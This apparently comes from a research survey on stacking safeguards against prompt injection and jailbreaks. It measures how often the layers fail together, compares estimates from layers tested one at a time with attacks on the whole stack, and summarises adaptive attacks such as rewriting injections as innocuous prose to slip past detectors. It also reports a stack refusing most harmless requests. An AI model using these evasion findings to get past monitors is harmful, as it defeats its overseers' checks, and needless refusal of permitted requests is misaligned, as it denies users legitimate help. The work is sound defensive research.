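Failing to detect a correlation doesn't establish that the layers are independent. To test for independence properly, a researcher decides beforehand how small a dependence would be negligible, then checks whether the whole interval falls within that range. Yang did this with the *odds ratio*, which divides the odds that a judge misses an action the rules also missed by the odds that it misses one the rules caught. It equals 1 under independence, and Yang set the acceptable range at 0.5 to 2. None of the four pairs qualified. For three of them, the set was too small for the pair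 to pass even if the estimate had been exactly 1. The interval for the rules and GPT-5.5 ran from 0.31 to 10.

Yang also tried a looser criterion, a φ below 0.30, which all four rule pairs met. Yang discarded the criterion because GPT-5.5 and Sonnet also met it, despite an odds ratio of about 8.5. That pair was bound to pass because its φ can't exceed 0.27.

The rules also did best on material their developers had worked with. They missed about 6% of dangerous actions in each of two collections, one that the developers had used to tune the rules and another for which they had patched the rules whenever an action exposed a gap. In the third collection, which covers cloud permissions, databases and other areas the rules weren't written for, they missed 46 of 87 dangerous actions, or 52.9%. Even if a layer like that fails independently of its partner, it lets through about half of what the partner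 misses.

All three collections came from Yang's own project, so Yang also ran the rules and three judges on risky shell scripts from another team. Every layer missed most of the 558 scripts. The rules missed 431, and the judges missed between 336 and 407. On the rescaled measure, pairs of the rules and a judge scored 0.43 to 0.49, about halfway between complete overlap and independence. Pairs of judges scored 0.11 to 0.19, closer to complete overlap. Combining the rules with a judge was therefore still better than combining two judges, but multiplying their bypass rates would have made the stack look safer than it was.

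Yang tested whether a developer adding a layer should pick the one with the best score on its own. For each candidate, Yang counted the additional dangerous actions it caught when added to three judges, then summed the counts over the four possible sets of three judges from a pool of four. In the counts below, an action referred to a human is a miss.

| Added layer | Its own miss rate | Extra actions caught |
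|---|---|---|
| Rules | 13.9% | 86 |
| Rules plus a set of cloud rules | 11.1% | 86 |
| Fourth judge | 13.3% | 22 |
| Blocklist of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

The cloud rules reduced the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth but did not improve the stack. In the collection that accounted for most of that reduction, all four judges had already caught every action that the new rules caught. The rule layer and the fourth judge have nearly the same miss rate, but the rule layer added about four times as much to the stack. The blocklist is a poor layer, but it caught a few actions that three judges had missed.

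### A control for the difficulty of the goals

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* tests an attacker who adapts to each layer, which Yang's data do not cover, though it studies jailbreaks rather than prompt injection. The researchers put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open model with weak safety training, and later repeated the work on Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses much more readily. For each safeguard, an automated search used knowledge of how the safeguard worked to look for prompts that would elicit 100 harmful behaviors. The researchers ran the search three times with different random seeds, typically trying 720 candidates per behavior.

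They first measured goal-level overlap, using a different prompt for each safeguard. One safeguard, a separate guard model that classifies prompts and replies, blocked almost everything. For the 15 pairs among the other six, φ ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Compared with zero, those figures would suggest that the safeguards share serious weaknesses.

The researchers instead compared them with a control, running the same search several times against the model with no safeguard and correlating the runs with each other. The average φ was 0.62. The search succeeded on about 74 of the 100 behaviors, so two runs would share about 55 successes if their successes were independent, while a φ of 0.62 implies about 67. The runs agree because some behaviors are easy to get out of Vicuna and others are hard, whatever defense surrounds it. They don't agree perfectly, mainly because the search is partly random.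 When the researchers graded the same replies twice, the two sets of labels correlated at φ = 0.93, so inconsistent grading explains only a small part of the gap.

Five of the 15 pairs had a φ above the control's, by at most 0.026. The control varied by 0.094 across its three pairs of runs, and the intervals for individual pairs of safeguards were typically about 0.34 wide. So the data don't show that any pair's failures are more strongly correlated than those of two runs against an undefended model. The highest φ was between two *probes*, classifiers that read the model's internal activations at different depths. The researchers had trained both on the same data, and this was the pair most likely to share a weakness because of its mechanism.

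The safeguards are still far from independent. With a φ of 0.6, multiplying two bypass rates underestimates how often attacks bypass both safeguards, whatever causes the correlation. The control only means that this experiment can't trace the correlation to the particular pairing of safeguards. They could still share a weakness. For example, all seven wrap the same model, and the researchers say their design can neither confirm nor refute that this makes them fail together.

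A control based on one or two runs can mislead. On Llama-2, the first two runs had a φ of 0.50 with each other, and no pair of safeguards exceeded that. The third run lowered the average to 0.30, and eight pairs exceeded that. The search succeeded on only about 15 of 100 behaviors, so a few changed results were enough to change φ a lot. Each search also needs its own random seed. With shared seeds, two safeguards that neither block nor change anything would go through an identical search and appear to fail together. The researchers acknowledge that an earlier version of their work used shared seeds.

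The researchers also estimated how much of the overlap comes from differences in difficulty between behaviors. One method measures the correlation between two safeguards after controlling for each behavior's success rate against the undefended model. This lowered the average φ for the 15 pairs from 0.585 to 0.171, a 71% reduction. The other method fits a statistical model in which each behavior has its own difficulty, the same for all safeguards, and the safeguards are otherwise independent. That model produces a φ of 0.487, or 83% of the observed value. Eckhardt and Lee described the same effect of shared difficulty for separately written programs.

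On Llama-2, difficulty accounted for only 34% of the association. With a different attack on Vicuna, in which a language model rewrites its own prompts, it accounted for 48%. Because the share changes with the model and the attack, a developer can't apply the 71% figure to another product.

Yang notes that the judges' φ values are similar to the 0.30 to 0.75 reported in an earlier version of the jailbreak study. This similarity means little because Yang compared verdicts on identical actions, while the jailbreak figures come from comparing searches that each generated their own prompts.

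### Layers that change nothing

The jailbreak researchers measured input-level overlap separately. They took the 100 final prompts from each of eight searches, seven against safeguards and one against the undefended model, and ran all 800 against every safeguard. They also ran them against the undefended model, which was essential for interpreting the results.

| Safeguard | Prompts blocked, out of 800 | φ with no defense | Attack success rate per prompt |
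|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for improbable text | 0 | 1.000 | 73.5% |
| Probe, early layer | 0 | 1.000 | 73.5% |
| Filter for unusual tokens | 7 | 0.981 | 72.8% |
| Probe, middle layer | 30 | 0.942 | 71.1% |
| System prompt that encourages refusal | 0 | 0.645 | 71.3% |
| Majority vote over altered copies of the prompt | 0 | 0.440 | 57.0% |
| Guard model | 786 | 0.071 | 1.4% |

The φ between the filter for improbable text and the early-layer probe is exactly 1, the highest possible value for shared failure, because neither layer had any effect. Both let all 800 prompts through and left the model's replies unchanged, so the harmful replies occurred in the same cases. Any two layers that neither block a prompt nor change the model's replies will appear perfectly correlated.

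This happens because the researchers recorded a miss whenever the model produced a harmful reply, whatever the reason. Yang instead recorded each layer's verdict. Under Yang's definition, a layer that blocks nothing misses every attack, and its φ is undefined because its column in the miss table never varies. The same problem can arise when testing an email assistant. If a tester counts a miss whenever the agent sends the resignation letter, a classifier that flags no emails and a judge that vetoes no actions will miss the same emails, the ones that fool the agent.

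The final column can't replace the comparison with no defense, because a safeguard can change which prompts succeed without much changing how many do. The system prompt that encourages refusal leaves the success rate almost unchanged, but its φ with no defense is only 0.645. For most pairs, φ could be predicted from just each safeguard's comparison with no defense. When at most one of the two safeguards changed how the model wrote its reply, the pair's φ was within 0.04 of the lower of their two values in the table. The pairwise figures mostly measure how much each safeguard changes the outcomes by itself, which a tester could learn without testing pairs.

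A layer can also block many prompts while adding little protection. On Llama-2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but its φ with no defense was 0.965, so Llama-2 would have refused nearly all of those prompts anyway. The filter for unusual tokens blocked only 295, but its φ was 0.520, so it stopped prompts that would otherwise have worked.

### Where the estimates break down

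When a layer almost never fails, φ depends on very few cases. In the jailbreak study, the search got past the guard model on about 3 of 100 behaviors and past most other safeguards on about 74. If one of those safeguards also failed on all three, φ would be only 0.10, the maximum for these rates. If it failed on two of the three, φ would be −0.03. Most of the researchers' single-run estimates for the guard model are close to one of these two values. Here a φ of 0.1 means that the second layer caught nothing the guard model missed, although a value that low would normally suggest that two layers complement each other well.

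This kind of analysis is least informative for strong layers, which are the ones developers most want to combine. According to the researchers, finding a method that stays informative for effective safeguards is an open problem. Testing more attacks helps only in proportion to the misses it produces. If a layer misses one attack in a thousand, it takes about 30,000 attacks to observe 30 misses.

The count of equivalent layers has the same problem. Among 129 dangerous actions in one of Yang's collections, no judge missed an action that the rules also missed, which gives only a lower bound on the count. Across all 560 actions, the full stack of rules and four judges missed two. This gives an estimate of 2.25 equivalent layers, with an interval from 1.74 to 3.09, so the data can't show whether the five-layer stack is equivalent to three independent layers or fewer than two.

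Researchers also haven't been able to determine how much of the overlap comes from difficulty rather than a shared mechanism. Yang scored each action's difficulty by how many layers missed it, excluding the two judges being compared. When the other two judges provided the score, difficulty accounted for 53.9% of the pairs' excess shared misses. When Yang added the rule layer to the score, the share fell to 31.8%, because the rules' misses carry little information about which actions are hard for a judge. With actions referred to a human counted as misses, the share was 61.8% without the rule layer and 48.1% with it. Nothing in the data favors one way of scoring over another, so Yang reports only the range from 31.8% to 61.8% and warns against treating the remainder as evidence of a shared mechanism.

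Yang also looked for a shared mechanism directly, by flagging actions whose text conceals a command through encoding or indirection. If concealment fooled language models in general, two judges should both miss a flagged action more often than an unflagged one. They did so less often, but this is weak evidence because there were at most three shared misses among the flagged actions.

The division helps a developer choose the next layer. If two judges fail together because both miss the same kind of concealment, a layer that decodes the text could catch what they miss. If the shared misses are simply hard cases, a new layer will probably do poorly on them too. The division isn't needed to find the joint rate on a fixed set, since the miss table already gives it.

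### Is there a measurement for prompt injection?

As of October 2026, there is no known published measurement of how often prompt injection layers miss the same attacks when the attacker adapts to them. Yang lists an adaptive attacker as unmeasured, and *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* states that its results establish nothing about prompt injection. Several 2026 studies come close in some respects.

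*Send a SCOUT First* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten detectors on the same 255 injection attacks. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, missed 11.8%, and a small trained classifier called DeBERTa missed 23.1%. If their misses were independent, both would miss 2.7% of attacks. The paper also reports miss rates by attack type. In the tool category, GPT-4o missed about 9 of 42 attacks and DeBERTa missed none, so DeBERTa must catch at least 9 of GPT-4o's 30 total misses. Most of the others are well-hidden injections, on which DeBERTa also did badly, and it could have missed all or none of them. The joint miss rate could therefore be anywhere from zero to about 8%, and calculating it would require the results for each attack. DeBERTa also blocked about a third of harmless inputs, which is a drawback for a developer considering the combination.

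A type of attack that every layer misses is more worrying than a moderate φ. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested three released detectors, one from the security company ProtectAI and two from Meta, on instructions planted in documents. All three missed instructions that change the form of the model's output, such as an order to answer in another language. They also scored the attacks they missed as almost certainly harmless, so a stricter threshold would catch few of them. An ordinary language model acting as a judge missed the same type of attack.

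Biswas traced it to the detectors' reliance on harmful-sounding content rather than on the presence of a planted instruction. A program without access to the detectors' internals raised their miss rates to nearly 100% by rewriting injections as innocuous prose. The study gives miss rates for each detector and type of attack, so it doesn't provide a φ. But an attacker who knew of this weakness would send only such attacks, so a φ measured on a broader mixture would have little bearing on the result.

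*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports the closest thing to an adaptive test of overlap, a small experiment that the developer of an open-source injection filter ran on that filter. The developer altered 20 attacks to exploit a known limit of one detector, which looks for sudden changes in writing style. That detector missed all 20, but the full stack caught them all. With the stack's trained classifier switched off, the other detectors still caught 14. This is some evidence that detectors with different mechanisms can catch attacks that others miss, though the developer never adapted the attacks to the whole stack. With only 20 attacks, the full stack's true miss rate on attacks of this kind could still be as high as 17%. On reworded injections inside business documents, the stack without the classifier missed 8 of 30.

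*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests against an adaptive attacker who tried to make models reveal secrets from their instructions. A combination of defenses that all relied on the model's own behavior still allowed some leaks, but the worst leak over 5,000 attacks scored 0.10 for severity, while each of those defenses alone had allowed a leak of 0.9 or more. Combining the layers clearly helped, but leak rates and severity scores for a whole configuration don't show which layers missed which attacks, so they can't show whether separate tests of the layers would have predicted the result.

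## What happens when the whole stack is attacked at once?

To check a composition estimate, a tester has to attack the assembled stack, using the same goals and the same kind of attacker, and compare the result with the estimate. The stack can be stronger or weaker than estimated.

Counting the goals an attacker can reach past each layer separately can underestimate the stack's robustness, because a single email has to get past every layer, and an email bland enough for the classifier may not be persuasive enough to sway the model.

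The stack can also be weaker because its layers interfere with each other. *Spotlighting*, one of the defenses that Abdelnabi and colleagues used in the LLMail-Inject contest, wraps the emails in delimiters, replaces the spaces with a short random string, and tells the model not to follow instructions in text marked this way. If a developer runs a classifier on the marked text, its input is very unlike ordinary prose, and the bypass rate measured by testing the classifier alone no longer applies. If the classifier runs before the text is marked, it receives the email as the attacker sent it.

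If every layer only accepts or rejects the same text, the order of the layers doesn't change what gets through, because an attack has to pass them all. The order only affects how much the stack costs to run and which layer's refusal the attacker meets first. But if any layer rewrites the text or changes how the model replies, reordering the layers creates a different system, which needs its own test.

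### Seven safeguards around one model

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* makes this comparison for jailbreaks, using the seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B described earlier. The two filters and two probes check the request first, followed by the guard model. The system prompt that encourages refusal and the majority vote over altered copies then shape the reply. One veto is enough to stop the request. The attacker's search program used knowledge of how every layer worked, and it started from prompts that had already succeeded against the undefended model.

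For the composition estimate, the researchers counted the harmful behaviors for which separate searches had beaten every layer. This is more careful than multiplying the layers' individual rates because it accounts for some behaviors being easier to elicit than others. They ran each search three times on each of 100 behaviors, so every rate below is based on 300 attempts.

| Stack | Estimate from separate tests | Best single layer | Whole stack attacked |
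|---|---|---|---|
| All seven layers | 1.7% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Six layers, without the guard model | 47.3% | 64.7% | 57.3% |
| Filter for improbable text, filter for unusual tokens | 65% | 72.0% | 72.3% |
| Both probes | 67% | 72.7% | 74.7% |
| Middle-layer probe, system prompt | 67% | 73.0% | 75.7% |
| Filter for unusual tokens, majority vote | 59% | 64.7% | 65.7% |

Because the guard model blocks so much, the researchers also ran the stack without it. The remaining six layers let through 57.3% of attempts, ten percentage points more than the estimate. Multiplying the layers' separate pass rates, which range from 65% to 75%, would have given a much less accurate estimate of about 14%.

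The six layers together outperformed the best single layer, the majority vote, which let through 64.7% of attacks on its own. The improvement was about 7 percentage points, less than half of the roughly 17 predicted from testing the layers separately. Even that improvement is uncertain because the 95% intervals overlap (51% to 62% for the stack and 59% to 70% for the majority vote).

None of the four pairs did better than its stronger layer alone. They did worse by 0.3 to 2.7 points, which is within the noise for 300 attempts, so the second layer probably did no harm. It added no protection that the test could detect, but it would still use computing time and cause false refusals.

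### Is the gap real, and where does it come from?

The researchers used McNemar's test, which suits paired yes-or-no results, to check whether the gap between the estimate and the attack could be due to chance. Each pair compares whether the stack was estimated to fail on a behavior in a given run with whether it did fail under attack. The test uses only the pairs that disagree. If neither method tended to give higher rates than the other, the disagreements would split about evenly, like coin tosses.

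The clearest example is Llama-2, where the six-layer stack failed 17 times when it was estimated to hold and held twice when it was estimated to fail. If both kinds of error were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand times (p = 0.0007). On Vicuna, the p-values for the six-layer stack and the four pairs ranged from 0.0005 to 0.0375.

These p-values are probably somewhat too small because they were calculated as if the three runs were independent. All three runs cover the same 100 behaviors, and if the estimate is wrong for a behavior in one run, it is likely to be wrong for that behavior in the others. Still, the gap had the same direction in all 15 single-run comparisons on Vicuna, so it is unlikely to be a fluke.

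The test has little power when there are few disagreements. With only five, the p-value is above 0.06 even if all five point the same way. The seven-layer stack produced few disagreements. On Vicuna it failed on 7 of 300 attempts and the estimate predicted 5, which gave a p-value of 0.69. On Llama-2 it never failed, and the estimate predicted one failure. The guard model provides nearly all of this stack's protection, and any method that predicts a failure rate close to zero would look accurate.

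The researchers attribute the gap to interactions between layers. For the pairs, randomness in the search is a simpler explanation. The estimate counts a behavior only if the search succeeded twice, once against each layer, so it misses behaviors where one of the searches failed by chance. In the control runs on Vicuna with no safeguard, two runs that each succeeded on about 74 behaviors shared only about 67. Treating those runs as tests of two layers would give an estimate of 67% for the stack, when the actual rate is 74%. That is a gap of 7 points with no layers to interact, and the gaps for the four pairs are 7 to 9 points. Since most of these safeguards barely affect this attack, randomness in the search could explain almost all of the gap for the pairs.

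An estimate for six layers counts a behavior only if attacks succeed on it six separate times, so chance failures are more likely to lower the estimate. This effect should be even stronger on Llama-2, where two runs against the undefended model each succeed on about 15 behaviors but have only about 6 in common. On Llama-2, the six-layer stack let through 6.3%, nearly five times the estimate of 1.3%, and did no better than its best layer, which let through 5.3% alone.

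The cause of the gap matters to a developer who wants a better estimate, because a longer search against each layer would shrink a gap that comes from luck but wouldn't remove one that comes from interactions between layers.

The success rates also depend on the grader, a language model that sometimes refused to judge harmful replies. It refused to judge 118 of the 2,646 replies it received from the assembled stacks. Counting those replies as failed attacks would have made the defense look stronger, since a second model judged 88 of them to be successful attacks. One of the researchers also labeled 618 replies by hand, most of them chosen because they were hard to grade automatically. The researcher found 494 harmful, compared with 402 for the automated graders. The true success rates may therefore be a few points higher.

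### What the stack does to harmless requests

Luck in the search can't explain the results on harmless requests, which involve no search. The researchers sent 100 of these requests, written as counterparts to the harmful behaviors, through each layer and then through the whole stack. Vicuna refused 8% of them with no safeguard and 8% to 39% with a single layer. The rate was highest with the system prompt that encourages refusal, which blocks nothing itself but makes the model decline more often.

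When the researchers tested the seven layers separately, at least one layer led to a refusal for 60 of the 100 requests. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that had passed every layer individually.

Two of the stack's layers change how the model produces its reply, and together they cause refusals that neither causes alone. The system prompt makes the model more likely to refuse, and the majority vote runs it on several garbled copies of the request. A stack of pure filters couldn't produce these extra refusals, because any request that every filter accepts would get through.

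The layers often refused the same requests, which should have lowered the combined refusal rate. Given this overlap, the separate tests implied a rate of 60%, compared with 81% if the layers had refused independently. But interactions between the layers cancelled the benefit of the overlap, and the actual rate was 83%, slightly worse than if the layers had been independent.

These requests are harder than ordinary traffic. The researchers had set each adjustable layer to block 1% of a collection of general instructions, but the middle-layer probe then blocked 26% of the 100 counterparts. On a second set of 400 harmless requests, from a benchmark for excessive refusal, the stack refused 398, compared with the 90% implied by the separate tests. An ordinary user would see far fewer refusals. But the seven-layer stack's 2.3% attack success rate comes from the same configuration that refused most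 of these borderline requests, so a developer should consider the two figures together.

### Fixed attacks and adapted attacks

A test of the whole stack can still use only fixed attacks. *A Multi-Agent LLM Defense Pipeline Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2025) tested pipelines of language models on 55 prewritten attacks. In one design, a coordinator screens the request before the main model sees it, and in another, a guard checks the main model's reply. Across what the paper describes as 400 evaluations, attacks succeeded 20% to 30% of the time without the defenses and never with them.

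Half of those 400 evaluations were run without any defense, and only 55 of these 200 attacks succeeded. Most of the attacks would therefore probably have failed against the defended systems even if the defenses had done nothing. The finding of zero successes against the defended systems is based on only about 55 cases where a defense could have made a difference.

The test also couldn't distinguish a good defense from a poor one. A simple rule-based filter, with patterns taken from the same collection of attacks, also scored a perfect 0%. Hossain and colleagues conclude that thorough detection matters more than a sophisticated design, but the scores would look the same if the attacks were too easy. They report that the pipelines kept working normally for harmless requests, but give no false refusal rate. They list adaptive attackers among the open problems.

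Nasr and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection, choosing and tuning a method for each defense. Most of the defenses had reported attack success rates near zero, but under these attacks the rate rose above 90% for most of the 12.

Some of the best comparisons come from AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office tasks with injected instructions. Nasr and colleagues used it to test Spotlighting and a defense that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The benchmark's own attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defenses. For a model trained to resist injection, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Three of the four separate detectors they tested let through more than 90% of adapted attacks, and the fourth let through 71%.

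More than 500 people also attacked the defenses in an online contest. On a selected group of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69% and the human contestants in all of them. The human figure counts a scenario as broken if any contestant succeeded, so it reflects the combined effort of a large crowd.

Nasr and colleagues attacked the defenses one at a time, so their attack success rates don't describe stacks. They mention that their attacks kept working when they combined several guardrails, but give no rate for the combination. Their search program could also see each detector's confidence score, which outside attackers seldom can. They still consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers.

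LLMail-Inject is closer to a stack that protects an email assistant. Contestants could adapt their attacks, and some levels ran one defense while others ran all of them. Abdelnabi and colleagues did not limit failed attempts, but they withheld the system prompt, the exact delimiters and the names of the assistant's tools.

A combined level may be harder to beat than a single-defense level partly because its defenses block more emails overall, including harmless ones. Three of the contest's defenses flag suspicious emails: a commercial classifier called Prompt Shield, a language model acting as judge, and TaskTracker, which checks a model's internal activations for signs that an email has diverted the model from its task. Each is tuned to flag fewer than 5% of harmless emails, so all three together could flag almost 15%.

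To measure what the combination itself adds, a tester would adjust the thresholds until both levels had the same false refusal rate. The tester would also need the same teams to put similar effort into both.

### Checks that run as ordinary code

The defenses that failed in these tests mostly rely on a model to recognize or ignore an attack. A program that applies a fixed rule to the model's output doesn't have to recognize the attack. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* reports nine configurations that put such a check alongside the usual defenses. The researchers hid three secrets in a chatbot's instructions, and an automated attacker, posing as the user, tried to get the chatbot to reveal them. The attacker made ten attempts per round for up to 500 rounds, adapting to the chatbot's replies.

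The nine configurations were no defense, each of six defenses alone, all six combined, and all except the output check. The output check is a few lines of ordinary code that block any reply containing text from the hidden instructions. Each of the other five defenses, used alone, eventually allowed near-complete disclosure, the first in round 39 and the last in round 277. Nothing leaked with the output check alone or with all six defenses combined, in three runs of 5,000 attacks on each configuration. The paper reports 15,000 attacks in total, although six runs of 5,000 make 30,000.

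This zero is weaker evidence than it looks. The grader counted a leak if the reply contained a secret, the chatbot's name, or at least seven consecutive words of the instructions. The output check blocks replies that contain text from those same instructions, so it stops nearly everything the grader could have counted. A reply that conveys a secret in other words or in an encoded form would get past both. The researchers acknowledge this, and they also saw the attacker learn things about the secrets from how the model refused. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells security testing and recommends its own product in the paper.

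For an agent that takes actions, the equivalent is a check on each tool call. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested one such check, Progent, which refuses any call its rules don't permit. Ordinary code applies the rules, but a language model writes them and updates them while the agent works. The adapted attack tried to get that model to permit the malicious action.

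The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and worked through three groups of AgentDojo tasks. The table gives the average attack success rate over three runs.

| Tasks | No defense, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace (email and calendar) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
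| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent cut the average success rate to about a sixth, and the adapted attack did no better than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues warn against reading much into this. They tried one handwritten attack on one weak model, and the work has not been peer reviewed. They suspect that the wording meant to reassure the rule-writing model also made the instruction less compelling to the agent, so the low success rate may be due as much to a poor attack as to the defense. They didn't try the obvious way around such a check, an attack that uses only actions the rules already permit.

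The agent also completed fewer of its tasks while under attack, 27% with Progent compared with 45% without it. An agent that gets less done may also carry out fewer of the attacker's instructions, so some of the protection could come from this drop. The defended agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

*AutoDojo* (2026) adds support for the idea with a broader test, covering ten defenses, five models and six groups of tasks. It uses a language model to rewrite the injected text within a small query budget. Against many of the defenses, the adapted injections succeeded far more often than the fixed ones. Some defenses still gave real protection, especially system-level defenses that don't depend on wording the prompt or filtering its contents.

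### Combinations that did better than their parts

In the secret-leaking study, five of the six defenses failed when used alone, each within 2,770 attacks, but those five combined kept the secrets through 5,000 attacks. Only 23 of the 5,000 leaked anything, at most the chatbot's name or a few phrases from its instructions. The worst leak scored 0.10 for severity, and a single secret would have added 0.30, so none of the three secrets appeared in a reply, though the grader would have missed a reworded one. This is one run with one attacker, but it is a clear case of weak layers protecting better together against an attacker who adapts.

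*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) provides the most systematic evidence for stacking. Luo and Han compared 15 defenses that check or modify the request, or check the reply, and combined the best of them. They tested the combinations against five types of jailbreak, each with a fixed budget of 5 to 80 queries per harmful goal. Against the three combinations they recommend, the attacks achieved 86.7%, 94.6% and 97.4% fewer goals on average. The quality of ordinary replies, as scored by a language model, fell by 8% to 10%.

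The reductions persisted on two newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, ranging from 85% to 100%. On those models, the combinations rejected between 1.2% and 8% of 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, far below the 83% in the seven-layer experiment. Stacking evidently doesn't have to make a product unusable, and much depends on which layers the developer picks and how they interact.

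Luo and Han also published the share of attacks that still succeed with each layer alone, compared with no defense. To check whether multiplying these shares predicts how well the layers work together, the table shows the product for each combination beside the measured result. The comparison is rough because the shares are averages over several attacks and two models.

| Combination | Product of single layers | Measured |
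|---|---|---|
| Two guards on the request | 13.8% | 17.7% |
| Two guards on the reply | 9.6% | 16.3% |
| All four guards | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| Four guards, a third reply guard and a safety reminder | 0.4% | 2.6% |

Every measured share is higher than the product, and the error grows with the number of layers. The product is too low by a factor of 1.3 for two guards on the request and by a factor of about seven for the six-layer combination. The measured share still falls with every added layer, so the layers were worth adding here, but multiplication overstated how much protection they gave.

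None of the attacks in this test targeted the defenses. Luo and Han chose the five types by how well they worked on undefended models, and acknowledge that this could miss attacks aimed at a particular defense. They considered choosing attacks to suit each defense, but thought that would look like cherry-picking. All three recommended combinations include PromptGuard, a small detector from Meta, and Nasr and colleagues got past a detector of that name more than 90% of the time with an adapted prompt injection. The other layers might still have caught those attacks, but a test with a fixed set of attacks can't show whether they would. McKenzie and colleagues built a pipeline that let through 0% of attempts by an off-the-shelf jailbreak method but 71% of attempts by a method designed to attack that pipeline.

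## How does the result depend on who attacks and how much they can spend?

McKenzie and colleagues measured both the 0% and the 71% on the same pipeline, changing only the attacker. Attackers differ in skill and in how many attempts they can make. Suppose three layers each miss 10% of attacks and fail independently, so that one attack in a thousand gets through. An attacker who sends a thousand different attacks, each with that 0.1% chance, still has a 63% chance that at least one succeeds.

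### Success after many attempts

Some testers report the share of scenarios in which the model resists all k attempts, which is one minus the ASR at k. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, call this the *attack resistance rate* after k adaptive attempts. If a model resists in 87% of scenarios, its ASR at the same k is 13%.

If every attempt has the same chance *p* of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^k. That gives

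ASR at k attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^k

Results for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, provide a test of this formula. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes that benchmark. Gray Swan built it from attacks that expert testers wrote in an online contest, keeping those that worked on several models. The system card charts results for indirect injections alone and for a combined set that adds direct injections and jailbreaks, where the attacker talks to the model. The Decoder doesn't say which set its figures belong to. Success rates were higher in the combined set, so if the figures come from there, they overstate the danger from a malicious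 email or web page. Both sets use a fixed collection of attacks, and Anthropic reports its tests with an adaptive attacker separately.

| Attempts | Published ASR | Formula with *p* = 4.7% | Mix of easy and immune scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.1% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% | 63.0% |

The formula is roughly right at ten attempts but badly wrong at a hundred, probably because some scenarios fall early while others resist many attempts. The last column shows a hypothetical mix in which each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of scenarios and no chance in the other 37%. This mix matches the three published figures to within half a percentage point, but other mixes fit them just as well, including some in which the resistant scenarios would eventually fall to a longer attack.

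Differences in difficulty between scenarios can only lower the curve. Easy scenarios are breached in the first few attempts, and later successes against them don't add to the count. The remaining scenarios are harder, so later attempts succeed less often. Among the scenarios that withstood ten attempts, a success rate of about 0.65% per attempt, a seventh of the rate on the first attempt, is enough to produce the rise from 33.6% to 63%.

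In a statistical model from *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, the harmful behavior the attacker was after accounted for 69% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded on Vicuna, and about 50% on Llama-2.

*AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) reports a more extreme case, in which they attacked Claude Haiku 5.5, a later Anthropic model, in 97 simulated office scenarios. A standard injection succeeded in four scenarios on the first attempt, and up to 528 further attempts on each of the rest succeeded in only two more. The formula would have predicted success in nearly all 97.

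Some scenarios may resist attack only because the agent can't do what the attacker wants. Damianakis and Psounis checked this for another model by giving it the attacker's task directly, as if the user had asked for it, up to 50 times. If the agent never completes the task even then, no injection is likely to succeed, and the highest possible ASR is below 100%.

A single per-attempt rate is therefore a poor guide to how often a persistent attacker will succeed. If each attempt has a 4.7% chance of success in every scenario, the attacker succeeds in nearly all of them within a hundred attempts. If each attempt has a 47% chance in a tenth of the scenarios and no chance in the rest, the ASR levels off at 10%. The reverse calculation fails too. Solving the formula for *p* using only the 63% ASR at a hundred attempts gives 1%, about a fifth of the published rate for one attempt.

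Testers can avoid the problem by publishing the ASR at several values of k, or the number of successes in each scenario. In the first example, the weakness is spread across all the scenarios, while in the second the developer can find and repair the few vulnerable ones.

### When later attempts do better

The formula also assumes that attackers don't learn, but adaptive attackers do, which pushes the curve up. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind allowed up to 320 queries in each of 100 scenarios. Their strongest attacker, a group of cooperating agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, attacked a target running on the same model. The target resisted in 87% of scenarios after 150 queries and in 66% after all 320.

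If the attacker's chance of success per query had stayed constant, 74% of scenarios would have survived the full budget. Fewer did, so later queries succeeded more often than earlier ones, though with only 100 scenarios this could be chance. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, resistance fell from 34% to 10%, which matches a constant chance per query. The attacker's learning and the differences between scenarios may have cancelled each other out there.

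In Anthropic's tests with more gradual attacks, the differences between scenarios had the larger effect. An adaptive attacker from Gray Swan tried to hijack Opus 4.5 while it wrote code with extended reasoning switched on. The attacker succeeded in 0.3% of cases with one attempt and 10% with 200 attempts. The formula for independent attempts gives 45% for 200 attempts.

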